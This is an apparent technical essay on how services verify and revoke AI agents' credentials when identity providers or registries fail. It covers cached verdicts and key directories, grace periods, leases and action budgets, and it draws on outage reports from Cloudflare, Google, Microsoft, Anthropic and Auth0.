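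The same problem applies to an override for agent checks. If a shop's staff must log in through the failed identity provider to change the rule, the shop is stuck with its current rule. It needs a way to log in that works without that provider, and it needs to test this before an outage.

### Surges of requests on recovery

Recovery from an outage can cause a new overload, because all the waiting programs send their requests at once. When Google's Service Control programs restarted in us-central1, they all read from the same database and overloaded it. Google had not built in randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failed attempt, by a partly random amount, so that the programs do not all retry together. Staff had to limit how many programs restarted at a time.

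An agent registry could face a surge of requests when it returns from an outage. Suppose 10,000 services each store an answer for T seconds before asking the registry again. The registry normally receives 10,000/T requests a second, or about 2.8 if T is one hour. If the registry is down for more than an hour, every stored answer expires and each service retries every r seconds. When the registry returns, it receives 10,000/r requests a second, or about 333 if r is 30 seconds. That is T/r times the normal load, or 120 times in this example.

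Cloudflare had a surge of this kind when its store began to recover at 20:23 UTC. Its services all tried to refill their caches, and errors continued while the infrastructure limited their requests. Access deliberately dropped identity requests from 19:32 until 20:25 to reduce load on the store. Even so, the rise in registration attempts from devices added enough load in several cities, including São Paulo and Philadelphia, that Cloudflare's systems moved ordinary web traffic elsewhere, and some of that traffic failed. Hartman and Desai say the company is building tools to bring parts of the store back gradually.

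Fail-closed rules can make surges worse, because refused agents may try again and the service may pass each retry on to the verifier. A service can avoid this by capping the number of requests it sends to the verifier and telling refused agents when to retry.

In February 2026, a surge in requests alone brought down a login system for software. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure of managed identities, which let programs on the Azure cloud log in without storing a password. Microsoft had accidentally blocked access to files that new virtual machines needed. When it restored access, a backlog of work resumed all at once, and the managed identity service failed in the East US region at 00:08 UTC on 3 February. Automatic retries multiplied the load, and a mechanism for routing around failures sent the traffic to West US, where the service also failed.

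Microsoft added capacity twice, but the retries used it up. It then removed all traffic, repaired the machines without load and gradually restored traffic. The failure lasted 5 hours 57 minutes and affected the creation and management of resources in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents. Newly created resources could also fail to log in. Microsoft does not report how many agents stopped working.

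Another surge, on 29 September 2026, affected agents although there was no identity failure. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a software update in the Sweden Central region cleared the caches of an internal service at a busy hour, and traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level. This disrupted Foundry Agent Service, on which customers run agents, and several other AI services for almost six hours. Automatic health checks caused much of the delay, because machines that couldn't reach their database failed the check and restarted, which left fewer machines for the remaining requests. Microsoft recovered by making the health check independent of any remote connection.

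### From these outages to agents' own logins

The two outages of June 2025 are only partial models for a failed agent verifier. Cloudflare ran both the product that made the decision and the store it depended on, so its staff could see the fault and begin work on moving the data. A shop that relies on another company's agent registry would probably know less about the fault and couldn't repair it. Both outages were accidents, so we can learn little from them about how an attacker would use a deliberate one. Neither company counted the orders lost to refusals or the tokens reused, so their reports can't supply values for L and G. The outages are better evidence of how failures spread through shared components and how services with different jobs respond to the same missing data.

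Outages in 2026 involved agents more directly, though the clearest cases involve people logging in to use an agent. On 29 September, errors began across Anthropic's services at 14:00 UTC. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the company reduced the errors at 14:36, but a second fault still kept many users from signing in or starting new sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Most services had recovered by 14:59. During the fault, Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out. Signing out would have ended a session that relied on an earlier successful login.

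A similar fault followed on 13 November. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) reports trouble with logins to Claude.ai and Claude Code from 09:58 UTC. *Claude AI outage resolved* (Kapoor, 2026), published at 15:04 UTC, reports that Anthropic had deployed a fix and marked the problem as resolved, so the login failure lasted at most about five hours. In both incidents, the check that failed controlled a person's access to an agent. A shop that can't verify an agent already at work faces a different decision, because it may know nothing about the person the agent is acting for.

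Outages at companies that provide logins for other businesses are closer to the shop's problem. According to outages.live's *Auth0* (2026), one such company, Auth0, had a partial failure in one US region on 19 November 2026. It affected logins by people and machine-to-machine logins, in which one program identifies itself to another. Agents can use machine-to-machine logins, although Auth0's notices do not mention agents. Auth0 reported the problem as mitigated 21 minutes after it began.

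The same page reports nine Auth0 incidents in 90 days, with a median length of 34 minutes. They were spread over several regions, so a single customer probably had fewer. A fault at a shared supplier can still affect nearly everyone. Auth0's *Elevated Errors on Public Cloud Environments* (2026) lists ten production regions affected on 28 April, when an outside company that carries its traffic had a disruption. A verdict stored for an hour would have covered all of a typical Auth0 incident, but only about a sixth of Microsoft's managed identity failure.

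## Cached verdicts and how long they can be trusted

A service that stored a verifier's answer before an outage can keep using it while the verifier is unreachable. How much this helps depends on what the service stored and what may have changed since.

### What a service can store

The simplest thing for a shop to store is the operator's key. With it, the shop can keep checking the operator's signatures without a connection, but it can't learn whether the operator has since withdrawn the key. A directory can also give each key start and end dates, which the shop can enforce offline. The sample key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for 30 days.

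A shop can also store a registry's reply that a particular credential is valid. It can then accept that credential again during an outage, but the reply doesn't cover any others. To save computing time, Web Bot Auth similarly lets a site check one signature and then issue a session credential, which the agent presents with later requests instead of signing each one. This session credential is in effect a stored verdict that the agent carries. It can outlast the signature unless the site gives it the same expiry time and scope.

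The ChainIT payment protocol that Blackburn and colleagues describe puts a formula on the age of a stored status record. The service may rely on the record only while

current time − time of issue ≤ min(limit for the risk tier, limit in the authority policy).

A cached status record can be used for the shorter of the periods that the risk tier and the policy allow. If the tier allows an hour and the policy allows ten minutes, the limit is ten minutes. The service also tests the age of the facts behind the record, such as a sanctions check or a professional licence, because a record issued a minute ago may rest on a sanctions check from last month. Each of these facts has its own age limit. If either test fails, the service must fetch the information again, so it can't approve the payment during an outage.

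A signed revocation list covers many credentials at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), another IETF draft, gives every token a position in a long row of bits, and the bit at that position records whether the token is still valid. The issuer compresses the row and signs it. Because of the signature, anyone can host a copy, and a service can use its copy offline. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125,000 bytes before compression. The W3C, which writes standards for the web, specifies a similar list with at least 131,072 entries. This list compresses to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials, so services can download it often.

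In an outage, a list has an advantage over a stored key or reply because it covers credentials the service has never seen. Suppose a shop holds an issuer's public key and the issuer's list from 11:50. An unfamiliar agent arrives at 12:10 with a credential from that issuer. The shop can check the signature and confirm that the credential was good at 11:50. If the issuer is also new to the shop, nothing in the cache helps, and the shop must refuse the agent or admit it unchecked.

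The W3C's design also lets the agent itself deliver the signed list, a practice called stapling. This helps when the shop can't reach the registry but the agent can. The shop should use whichever list has the later date, the agent's or its own, since a thief would choose a list from before the revocation.

A stored refusal can go out of date too, unless it records a permanent revocation. In the W3C's scheme, an issuer can reverse a suspension, so a stored suspension verdict may keep out an agent the issuer has since reinstated.

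Some designs try to avoid storing revocation status. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if a service checks tokens purely offline. One remedy it considers is a token that needs refreshing, so that a revoked token soon fails to refresh. Refreshing delays the agent's work and still depends on a remote issuer. If the issuer is down for longer than a token lasts, the agent can't get a new one and loses access to every service that requires it.

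### A directory without the key and a directory that doesn't answer

Section 6.10 of the Web Bot Auth draft covers what a service should do with its stored keys when it tries to refresh them. Suppose a shop fetches an operator's key directory at 09:00, finds key K in it, and fetches the directory again at 15:00.

If the shop fetches a proper directory that doesn't list K, it has evidence that the operator has withdrawn the key, so it replaces its old copy and stops accepting signatures made with K. If the fetch fails, the shop has no evidence either way and must keep its 09:00 copy. Meunier and Major explain that if a failed fetch deleted stored keys, one operator's outage would revoke its keys everywhere at once.

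The distinction makes sense because a missing key greatly raises p, the probability that the credential is bad, while an accidental outage hardly changes it. A functioning directory seldom loses a key unless someone removed it. A broken disk or a DNS fault is about equally likely whether or not a thief has the key. The rule would be less sound if attackers caused most outages.

Section 6.10 preserves the stored copy but doesn't extend its lifetime. If the operator set a lifetime of one day, the copy expires at 09:00 the next morning. The shop may then be unable to link the key to the operator's URL. If it holds the key by some other means, it can still check signatures, but it may identify the agent only as the holder of that key. That's enough to recognise a returning customer, but not to apply a rule written for a named operator.

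A service must treat any reply without the status code 200, which means success, as a failed fetch. If an operator discovers that a key has been stolen and deletes its whole directory, services will therefore get a "not found" error and keep accepting the key until their cached copies of the directory expire. To withdraw the key, the operator has to publish a working directory that omits it.

A service can also drop good keys by mistake. If a faulty software update publishes a well-formed directory with an empty list of keys, each service that refreshes will probably treat the empty list as a withdrawal. Blank fields crashed Google's Service Control in a similar accident. Section 6.10 protects against a directory that doesn't respond, but a service that follows it still can't tell when the directory's contents are wrong.

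Some services will get keys from a third party's list instead of fetching every directory. Two copies of a directory may then disagree, and the draft gives precedence to the one produced later, even if it arrived first. If the shop fetched a directory at 09:00 and at 10:30 receives a list containing a copy made at 08:00, it keeps the 09:00 copy. Without this rule, a delayed list could restore a key the operator had withdrawn.

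For the shop to credit a request to the operator's URL, the listed copy must also carry a signature made with the key itself. That signature has an expiry date, after which the shop may no longer use the copy for this purpose. If an operator signs for one hour and the list comes out once a day, every service that depends on the list loses the link between key and URL for 23 hours out of 24. A short expiry doesn't speed up revocation either. Services learn of a withdrawn key only from the next edition of the list, so faster revocation requires more frequent publication. Meunier and Major advise operators to set the expiry well beyond the list's publishing interval.

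### Keeping "unverified" separate

If the shop has no usable copy and can't fetch one, the outcome is "unverified". Appendix C.1 of the draft advises sites to treat this as one signal among the others they use to manage bots. That is safer than treating it as "verified", which makes the site fail open without having decided to, or as "invalid", which makes it fail closed.

Recording signatures that couldn't be checked as "invalid" can also do harm after the outage ends. Google suggests that sites that check signatures after responding count a bad result against the caller's later requests. If such a site counts an unreachable directory as a bad result, honest agents will have the same record as forgers after the outage.

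Not all products distinguish an unreachable key directory from a failed check. AWS documents four results for Web Bot Auth in its web firewall: verified, invalid, expired, and unknown bot, which means that the key is not in the directory. It lists no separate label for a directory that the firewall couldn't reach. A "verified" label exempts an agent from the firewall's rule for AI bots, so an agent that lost the label in an outage would also lose the exemption.

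ModPageSpeed's manual *Verify AI crawlers with Web Bot Auth* describes a tool that runs on a site's own server and counts signatures with unknown keys as invalid. The effect is mild because the tool only labels and counts requests and never blocks them. It otherwise handles outages well. The site owner lists the key directories in advance, and the tool refreshes them in the background, so a check never waits for the network. However, the tool can't verify any agent whose directory is not on the list.

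A service may also store a failed fetch so that it doesn't repeat the fetch for every request. Meunier and Major limit this storage to five minutes. A stored failure doesn't prove that a signature is invalid. Suppose a DNS fault lasts 30 seconds and an agent arrives during it. If the shop kept the failure for a day, as it would keep a successful reply, it would be unable to verify that agent for a day.

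### One day or five minutes

If an operator withdraws a key just after a shop fetches it, the shop keeps accepting the key for almost the whole cache lifetime, T. If withdrawals come at random moments, the average delay is T/2. An outage doesn't lengthen the maximum delay as long as the shop stops using its copy of the key when that copy expires.

The sample directories in the Web Bot Auth draft and Cloudflare's documentation both have a lifetime of 86,400 seconds, or one day. These are examples, not recommendations, but implementers often copy examples.

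*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes a much shorter lifetime for directories run by a hosting company. Many small operators have no website on which to publish keys, so a host could publish directories for hundreds or thousands of them while each operator keeps its own private key. Singh's software for such a host sets the lifetime to 300 seconds. Singh argues that a day is reasonable for a single operator whose keys rarely change, but a host with many customers has to withdraw keys routinely, and each withdrawal may matter for security. A short lifetime also limits the damage if an attacker breaks into the host and inserts a false key, since services drop that key soon after the host removes it.

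For a hosted key, the delay includes both the lifetime and the time the host takes to act on a customer's request and remove the key from every copy it serves. Singh would require hosts to publish the maximum time they take to do this. If a host takes up to two minutes and the lifetime is five, a stolen key can keep working for seven minutes after the customer reports it.

With a five-minute lifetime, each service fetches the file up to 288 times a day instead of once. Singh recommends conditional requests, which download the file only if it has changed, so most of these fetches are small. An outage at the host is a bigger problem, because it denies access to every customer whose keys the host publishes. Singh wants hosts to run their directories as reliably as authoritative DNS servers.

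### A 148-minute outage

Cloudflare's June 2025 outage lasted 148 minutes, by the company's own count. Suppose key directories went down for that long, and a shop had stored many agents' keys at different times, so its copies expire at an even rate. If each copy has a lifetime of T minutes, the share that has expired after t minutes of outage is t/T, up to 100%.

With a lifetime of 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, the share at the end is 148/1,440, or about 10%. With a five-minute lifetime, every copy expires within the first five minutes, and the shop can't check any of its known agents for the remaining 143 minutes. The table also includes a one-hour lifetime and the 12-hour lifetime that Looker and colleagues use in their sample status list.

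| Cache lifetime | Longest time a withdrawn key keeps working | Copies expired at the end of the outage | Average share expired during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 100%, from minute 60 | 79.7% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100%, from minute 5 | 98.3% |

Cutting a cached verdict's lifetime from a day to five minutes makes the maximum revocation delay 288 times shorter, but it raises the average share of unverifiable agents from about one in twenty to nearly all of them. About 80% of that rise occurs by the time the lifetime is cut to one hour, because the outage lasts more than two hours.

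The calculation depends on the copies having different ages. If the shop restarted its servers at noon and fetched every directory then, all the copies would expire at noon the next day, and an outage then would affect every agent at once. Appendix C.4 therefore suggests randomly varying the refresh times. It also suggests refreshing in the background, but the table leaves out the benefit of doing this before the copies expire.

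Suppose the shop stores directories for 24 hours but refreshes each one every 12. When an outage begins, each copy has at least 12 hours left, so none expires during the 148 minutes. While the network works, the shop accepts a withdrawn key for at most 12 hours instead of 24. If it refreshes every five minutes and keeps the 24-hour limit, that delay falls to five minutes, and the shop can still use its copies for almost a day when the directory is unreachable. The draft allows a service to fetch a directory again to pick up new and removed keys, but a small operator might not want 288 requests a day from every shop.

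The shop then has one revocation delay for normal days and another for outages. During an outage, it can keep accepting a withdrawn key for up to 24 hours. Early refreshing removes most of the drawback of a long lifetime, but only when the directory is reachable.

### Pushed revocations

A registry can send out each revocation as it happens instead of waiting for services to ask. South describes the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security events between companies in near real time. It is meant to help with a problem South calls "largely unsolved". An agent can pass a restricted copy of its token to another agent without contacting the issuer, and when the user cancels the first agent's access, nothing immediately carries the cancellation down the chain.

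*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents that records identities and revocations on a blockchain. Its security proofs assume that a service reads an agent's identity from the finalised record and never from a local cache that could change. Reading the blockchain for every decision of a trading bot would be too slow, so the service may store the agent's identity and authorisation for a short, fixed period and clear them when the registry pushes a revocation. Between readings, the service depends on that push to learn that an agent has been revoked.

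One design adds a waiting period for large trades. In its example, any trade above $10,000 must wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while finalising a revocation takes only about 20 blocks. An owner who revokes the agent soon after it submits the trade can therefore still stop the trade. The wait works only if the party that executes the trade can read the blockchain when the wait ends.

If a service relies on pushed revocations, it can't distinguish a failed connection from an hour in which nobody revoked anything, because no pushes arrive in either case. A cache lifetime doesn't have this weakness, since stored answers expire even during an outage. A registry can make missed pushes detectable by sending a signed status message at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, so that the service notices a missing one. The service still needs a maximum age for its stored answers,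 because a missing message doesn't show which answers have been revoked.

### Does "last known good" suit revocation?

After global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, Cloudflare began to prefer the last known good configuration. If none exists, its teams choose between failing open and failing closed by asking whether a service with reduced functions would be better than no service.

The policy suits the failures that led to it. In both outages, Cloudflare's software received new data that it couldn't handle. The software had been running safely on the old data, so going back to that data was the cautious choice.

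Revocation depends on new data to protect the service. An old configuration will usually still work, because little about it depends on the outside world, but a credential that was valid yesterday may since have been stolen, and the update that the service is missing may be the one that revokes it. If the service then falls back on its cached verdict, the thief keeps the access that the operator tried to remove.

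When Cloudflare's software rejects an unreadable file, it has detected that an update exists, and engineers can repair the file. But a shop cut off from a registry can't tell whether it is missing one revocation, a hundred or none.

Another part of Cloudflare's reforms would be harmful if a company applied it to revocations. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, watches the effect on traffic, and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. But a revocation should reach every service at once. It is also meant to make some requests fail, and an automatic monitor could treat those failures as a fault and restore the revoked agent's access.

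Failing stale works better for keys. Most changes to a key directory are routine replacements, where the operator publishes the new key beside the old one before using it. A shop with yesterday's directory can therefore usually check today's signatures. The check will fail if the operator signs with a key the shop hasn't fetched, so operators should publish a new key at least one cache lifetime before its first use. An operator replacing a stolen key can't give that notice, and during an outage, shops with the old directory may reject its honest agent while still accepting the thief.

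For revocation status, the rule needs an age limit, and the earlier comparison of losses gives a rough way to set one. The service should admit an agent while the odds that its credential is bad are below G/L, the loss from refusing a good agent divided by the harm from admitting a bad one. Suppose that issuers revoke a fraction h of credentials each day, and that a revoked credential turns up m times as often as a good one. After t days without news, the odds that a request comes from a credential revoked since the last update are about m × h × t, as long as h × t is small. The stored answer is therefore good enough while

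t < G / (L × m × h).

If issuers revoke one credential in 10,000 each day, and revoked credentials turn up as often as good ones, the shop that loses $1 by refusing a good agent and $1,000 by admitting a bad one can rely on a stored answer for ten days. If thieves use revoked credentials so heavily that they turn up 100 times as often as good ones, the limit falls to 2 hours 24 minutes. An answer fetched just as Cloudflare's outage began would have reached that limit four minutes before the outage ended.

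The rates in this example are invented, and m is the hardest to estimate. Many revocations are routine, such as when a company retires an agent, and those credentials may never appear again, which lowers m. A stolen credential used by software that makes 100 calls a second raises m by far more than a factor of 100. A shop that doesn't know which kind of revocation it is missing should assume the credential was stolen when it sets the limit, at least for actions it can't undo.

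## Grace periods and limits on the number of actions

A service that has chosen an age limit for stored verdicts still needs a procedure for applying it while its checks are failing. The usual one is a grace period, extra time during which the service keeps using an expired answer because the verifier is unreachable. With T for the cache lifetime and E for the grace period, it works like this:

1. Each time the verifier replies, the service stores the verdict and the time s at which it sent the question.
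2. Until s + T, the service uses the stored verdict without asking again.
3. After s + T, it asks again. Any reply, including "revoked", replaces the stored verdict, and the service returns to step 1.
4. If no reply comes and the time is still before s + T + E, the service acts on the stored verdict.
5. After s + T + E, it refuses the agent until the verifier replies.

Suppose T is 10 minutes, E is 20 minutes, and a shop gets a "valid" verdict on an agent at 12:00. The connection fails at 12:05. The shop admits the agent as usual until 12:10, admits it under the grace period until 12:30, and then turns it away.

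The value of s has to come from the last successful check. A programmer who keeps a single "last checked" field may well update it after every attempt, even a failed one. If the shop retries once a minute, each failed retry then moves the deadline a minute later, so the shop never reaches step 5 and keeps admitting every agent it already knew until the outage ends.

Starting the grace period at the first failed attempt is also a mistake. An agent that the shop last checked on Monday may come back on Friday, during an outage. The first failed attempt happens on Friday, so the shop would give 20 minutes of grace to a verdict that is four days old. A restart can cause the same error if the service keeps s only in memory and sets it to the current time at startup.

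### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, dealt with a similar problem for files. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and a copy went out of date when somebody changed the original. Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server grant each workstation a lease on the file for a fixed time. Until the lease expires, the server lets nobody change the file unless the leaseholder agrees.

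In their example, a workstation takes a 10-second lease on a typesetting program. During those ten seconds it can run its own copy without asking the server, but afterward it has to ask again. If someone installs a new version in the meantime, the server asks the leaseholders for approval and waits. A workstation that has lost its connection can't approve, but its lease runs out within ten seconds and the installation goes ahead.

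When leases are applied to credentials, the verdict "valid" takes the place of the file, and a revocation takes the place of a change to the file. If a registry is waiting for an offline service to confirm a revocation, leases limit the wait to one term, T. After that, no service is still acting on the old verdict, provided that each one stops when its lease ends. A service with a grace period, E, may keep acting on the old verdict for T + E. If each service picks its own E and doesn't disclose it, the registry can't determine when a revocation has taken effect everywhere.

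The 60-second attestation period in Sharma's design works like a lease with no grace period. The Andrew file system was at the other extreme, and Gray and Cheriton describe it as having in effect an infinite lease. Its server notified workstations of changes, but if it couldn't reach one, it made the change anyway and left that workstation using the old copy. The workstations polled the server every ten minutes, which limited how long they could use an old copy.

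Leases depend on clocks that run at nearly the same speed. If the registry's clock runs fast or the service's runs slow, the service may keep using a lease after it has expired on the registry's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra checks. In *Leases*, the holder therefore shortens its term by the message delay plus an allowance for clock error.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) uses time-limited leases for AI agents that run jobs on supercomputers. Each program regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, to a group of coordinators, which reply with a lease. The program counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin. With a one-second margin, a program that sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and receives a 10-second lease at 12:00:02 stops at 12:00:09, before the lease expires on any coordinator.

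### A grace period set by the publisher

*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defined a standard way to express a grace period on the web. A server can attach an instruction called stale-if-error to a response, which lets a cache reuse an expired copy for a stated number of seconds if the server can't be reached or returns an error. In Nottingham's example, a response is fresh for 600 seconds and usable on error for 1,200 more. If the cache requests a new copy after 900 seconds and gets an error, it can return the old one. Once the copy is more than 1,800 seconds old, the cache has to pass the error on.

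The cache measures the age of the response itself, and it should include that age when it returns an expired copy. Otherwise, another cache that receives the copy could treat the old verdict as new and give it a second lifetime and grace period.

Under Nottingham's stale-if-error rule, only server faults and failed connections count as errors. A "not found" reply does not, so a cache would pass it on once its copy had expired, even with time left in the grace period. Web Bot Auth treats that reply as a failed fetch, so a designer who adds a grace period to the protocol should end the period when the directory returns "not found". Otherwise, when an operator deletes its directory to withdraw a stolen key, the thief can keep using the key until the grace period ends.

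Nottingham writes that stale-if-error raises no security concerns beyond those of ordinary web caching. That is reasonable for a news page, but a grace period for a credential also gives a thief more time to use it. Letting the publisher choose the length of the grace period still has an advantage, because a registry knows how often it revokes credentials and can send all services the same limit.

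### Microsoft Entra's three days

Microsoft Entra, which handles logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud, applies a grace period on a very large scale. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* describes a backup login service that has protected Outlook on the web and SharePoint since 2019. Its systems and network paths are separate from the main service's. While the main service works, the backup copies data about successful logins, and during an outage it uses that data to issue new access tokens. Microsoft says more than 90% of Entra's authentications renew existing sessions, so a backup that handles only those can keep most people working.

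The backup admits a user who logged in successfully to the same application from the same device within the last three days. The backup login must not require any action from the user, such as typing a password. The user must also belong to the organisation whose data they want, so guests from other organisations get no access. The backup refuses new sessions and any user who has had a revocation event, such as a password change, since their last login.

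Some of the backup's information is out of date. Microsoft explains that during an outage, a user whose access depends on a role, such as administrator, keeps that access based on the role they had at their last evaluation. The backup also can't check whether an issuer has newly revoked a certificate, so it relies on the check from the last time it saved the session. However, it subscribes to the same stream of revocation events as the main service, so an administrator who needs to shut someone out quickly should revoke the session directly.

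Administrators can turn off this reliance on old data for individual policies through a setting called resilience defaults, which is on by default. With the setting off, Entra denies access whenever it can't evaluate a condition in real time, so the policy fails closed. This can block far more people than intended. If the policy applies to a role, Entra can't check who holds that role during the outage, so it also blocks users without the role. Microsoft suggests applying such policies to named individuals instead.

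Administrators cannot test this choice in advance, because Microsoft offers no way to simulate an outage for one organisation. Its documentation is also inconsistent about policies that make people log in again at set intervals. One article states that such a policy reduces the backup's coverage, and another states that the backup extends sessions despite the policy. An organisation that needs to enforce an hourly login during an outage should disable resilience defaults for that policy.

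Whether the backup system covers an AI agent depends on the kind of identity the agent uses. The system protects Azure's managed identities but not service principals, the identities that companies register for their own programs. Abdo, who leads Microsoft's identity engineering, wrote in 2024 that the company planned to cover all infrastructure logins, including those of outside developers, within a year. Covered identities can still fail, as managed identities did for almost six hours in February 2026.

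A three-day grace period is sensible for an office worker who reads email, but an agent making 100 calls a second would make almost 26 million calls in that time.

### Speed multiplied by time

If an agent makes v calls a second and can keep working for W seconds after its revocation, it can make up to v × W unauthorised calls. A fast agent therefore needs a very short window. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests tokens that last about five minutes, which is short for a person but long enough for an agent making 100 calls a second to make 30,000 calls.

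Parakhin used a simulation to compare four ways of stopping an agent whose credential has been revoked. The agent, a simple program with no language model, performed 100 operations per time step, or tick. The registry revoked its credential at tick 0.

| Method | Time until the agent stopped | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| A check every 23 ticks, with a delay of one tick | 24 ticks | 2,400 |
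| The registry sends a notice at once, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | 5 ticks | 500 |
| The credential allows 50 operations before renewal | Less than one tick | 50 |

Parakhin ran each method ten times with different random seeds, but nothing in this scenario was random, so each method produced the same number every time and the repeat runs added no information. The results also match the formulas exactly, because the simulation applies the same rules. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how real agents or networks behave.

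The paper calls the second method "check-on-use", but the check happens every 23 ticks. A check before every operation would stop a revoked agent almost at once, but it would require a network request each time and would get no answer during an outage.

The third method depends on the notice arriving. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it arrives only partway. They set up eight gateways, programs that decide whether an agent's calls reach a tool. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored every notice, but its gateways still admitted 112 of the 225 test calls in each of the 30 rounds. The share follows from the set-up, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the isolated gateways.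 The experiment is still a useful warning against treating a confirmed delivery as a completed revocation in a registry. Liu and colleagues add that no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway, so the gateway needs a limit it can apply by itself.

### Budgets of actions

The last method in Parakhin's table limits the number of actions. The registry issues a credential with a budget of n actions, and each action reduces the budget by one. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to get a new credential from the registry.

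Suppose the agent has used k of its n actions when the registry revokes it. It can take n − k more before it has to ask for a renewal, which the registry refuses. It can therefore take at most n unauthorised actions. Acting faster uses up the remaining actions sooner but doesn't raise this limit.

Limiting the number of actions requires more frequent renewal. If each renewal takes as long as one action, a limit of 50 actions adds 2% to the agent's work and a limit of 10 adds 10%. A faster agent also renews more often, so the load on the registry grows with the agent's speed, even though the number of unauthorised actions does not.

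Budgets have little advantage over expiry times when agents are slow. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten agents in a bank each acted in about half of the ticks. They performed about 30 unauthorised operations when credentials expired after 120 ticks and about 32 with a budget of 60 operations. In a third scenario, a budget cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 184 compared with time-limited credentials, but those credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire.

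Renewal fails when the registry is unreachable, so during an outage the agent can use only what is left of its allowance. Parakhin notes that the limit holds whether or not the agent can reach the registry. The table compares a slow agent, which takes one action a minute, with a fast one, which takes 100 a second. Both start the outage with a full allowance.

| Limit | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
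| One hour | 60 actions, stops after 1 hour | 360,000 actions, stops after 1 hour |
| 300 actions | 300 actions, stops after 5 hours | 300 actions, stops after 3 seconds |
| Whichever comes first | 60 actions, stops after 1 hour | 300 actions, stops after 3 seconds |

In a 148-minute outage, the action budget alone would let the slow agent work throughout, while the time limit would stop it after 60 minutes. But a budget alone could also let a thief take one valuable action a day for most of a year. A service should normally apply both limits.

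For the fast agent, a budget of 300 actions is close to failing closed. The agent would need 204,000 actions to work at full speed through Auth0's median incident of 34 minutes, and a budget that large protects very little. The agent could instead slow to one action every 30 seconds, which would make 300 actions last 150 minutes. An agent that knows its balance can save it for the steps that matter most. Agents that renew only at zero will enter an outage with half their budget left on average, and they can avoid this by renewing earlier.

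A budget also makes L, the harm from admitting a bad agent, easier to estimate. If a shop caps each order at $20, a budget of 50 orders limits the loss to $1,000 in goods, however long the outage lasts. A time limit also caps the loss if the shop limits the agent's speed. Parakhin objects to speed limits because a slowed agent still holds its credential and never has to check whether the registry has revoked it. That is a good reason to prefer budgets on normal days, but during an outage the agent can't check under either rule.

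Grace periods and limits on the number of actions do not control which actions the agent takes. A thief with 50 actions left can choose the 50 most harmful ones, and Parakhin leaves this problem open.

### Keeping count

A budget limits an agent only if nobody can reset or copy the count. In *AgentCap* (2026), a token carries its starting budget in signed form, so a gateway can confirm it offline. The remaining budget changes with every action, so the gateway has to track it itself. If an agent uses the same token at five services that can't reach one another, and each keeps its own counter, it can use the full budget five times. The services can't share a counter during an outage, so the registry should divide the budget among them beforehand.

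Delegation causes the same problem. *AgentCap* requires that a sub-agent's budget be no larger than its parent's, but that condition alone would let an agent with 50 actions create ten sub-agents with 50 each. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for teams of agents, subtracts each sub-agent's budget from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own budget.

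Retries can also let an agent exceed its limit. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only which tokens it has seen will issue a new token, and the agent will transfer the money twice. Their paper, *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, proposes attaching the budget to the user's original approval, in a permanent record that survives crashes and covers all tokens and sub-agents.

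*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget that all of one owner's sub-agents share and that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. This limits bursts well, but the total allowance would keep growing during an outage. A budget meant to protect against missed revocations should refill only after a successful check.

### Stopping partway through a task

Suppose an agent is booking a trip when its time or budget runs out. It has booked the flight, sent a payment for the hotel without getting a reply, and not started on the car. *HearthNet* (2026), a design for agents that run smart homes, would class the flight as confirmed, the hotel as in-flight and the car as blocked. The agent only needs to record the flight, and the car can wait. The hotel is difficult because the agent doesn't know whether its payment went through.

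Retrying a payment can result in a double charge. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not take effect, if repeating the action does no harm, or if the receiver discards duplicates. To make duplicates harmless, Xu and colleagues' system records that an action is about to start and gives it a unique key, which every retry reuses. A hotel that has already processed the key returns the earlier result instead of charging again. If the hotel doesn't support such keys, the agent should check its booking status before doing anything else.

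Undoing a step is also risky, since the hotel may refuse to cancel. The agent should therefore finish a step that is nearly complete, undo one that it can't finish, and avoid starting one that it may have to abandon. It can do this only if it stops new work before it runs out of actions. With a limit of 300 actions, it might keep the last ten for status requests and cancellations, and begin the hotel booking only if it has enough actions left to complete it.

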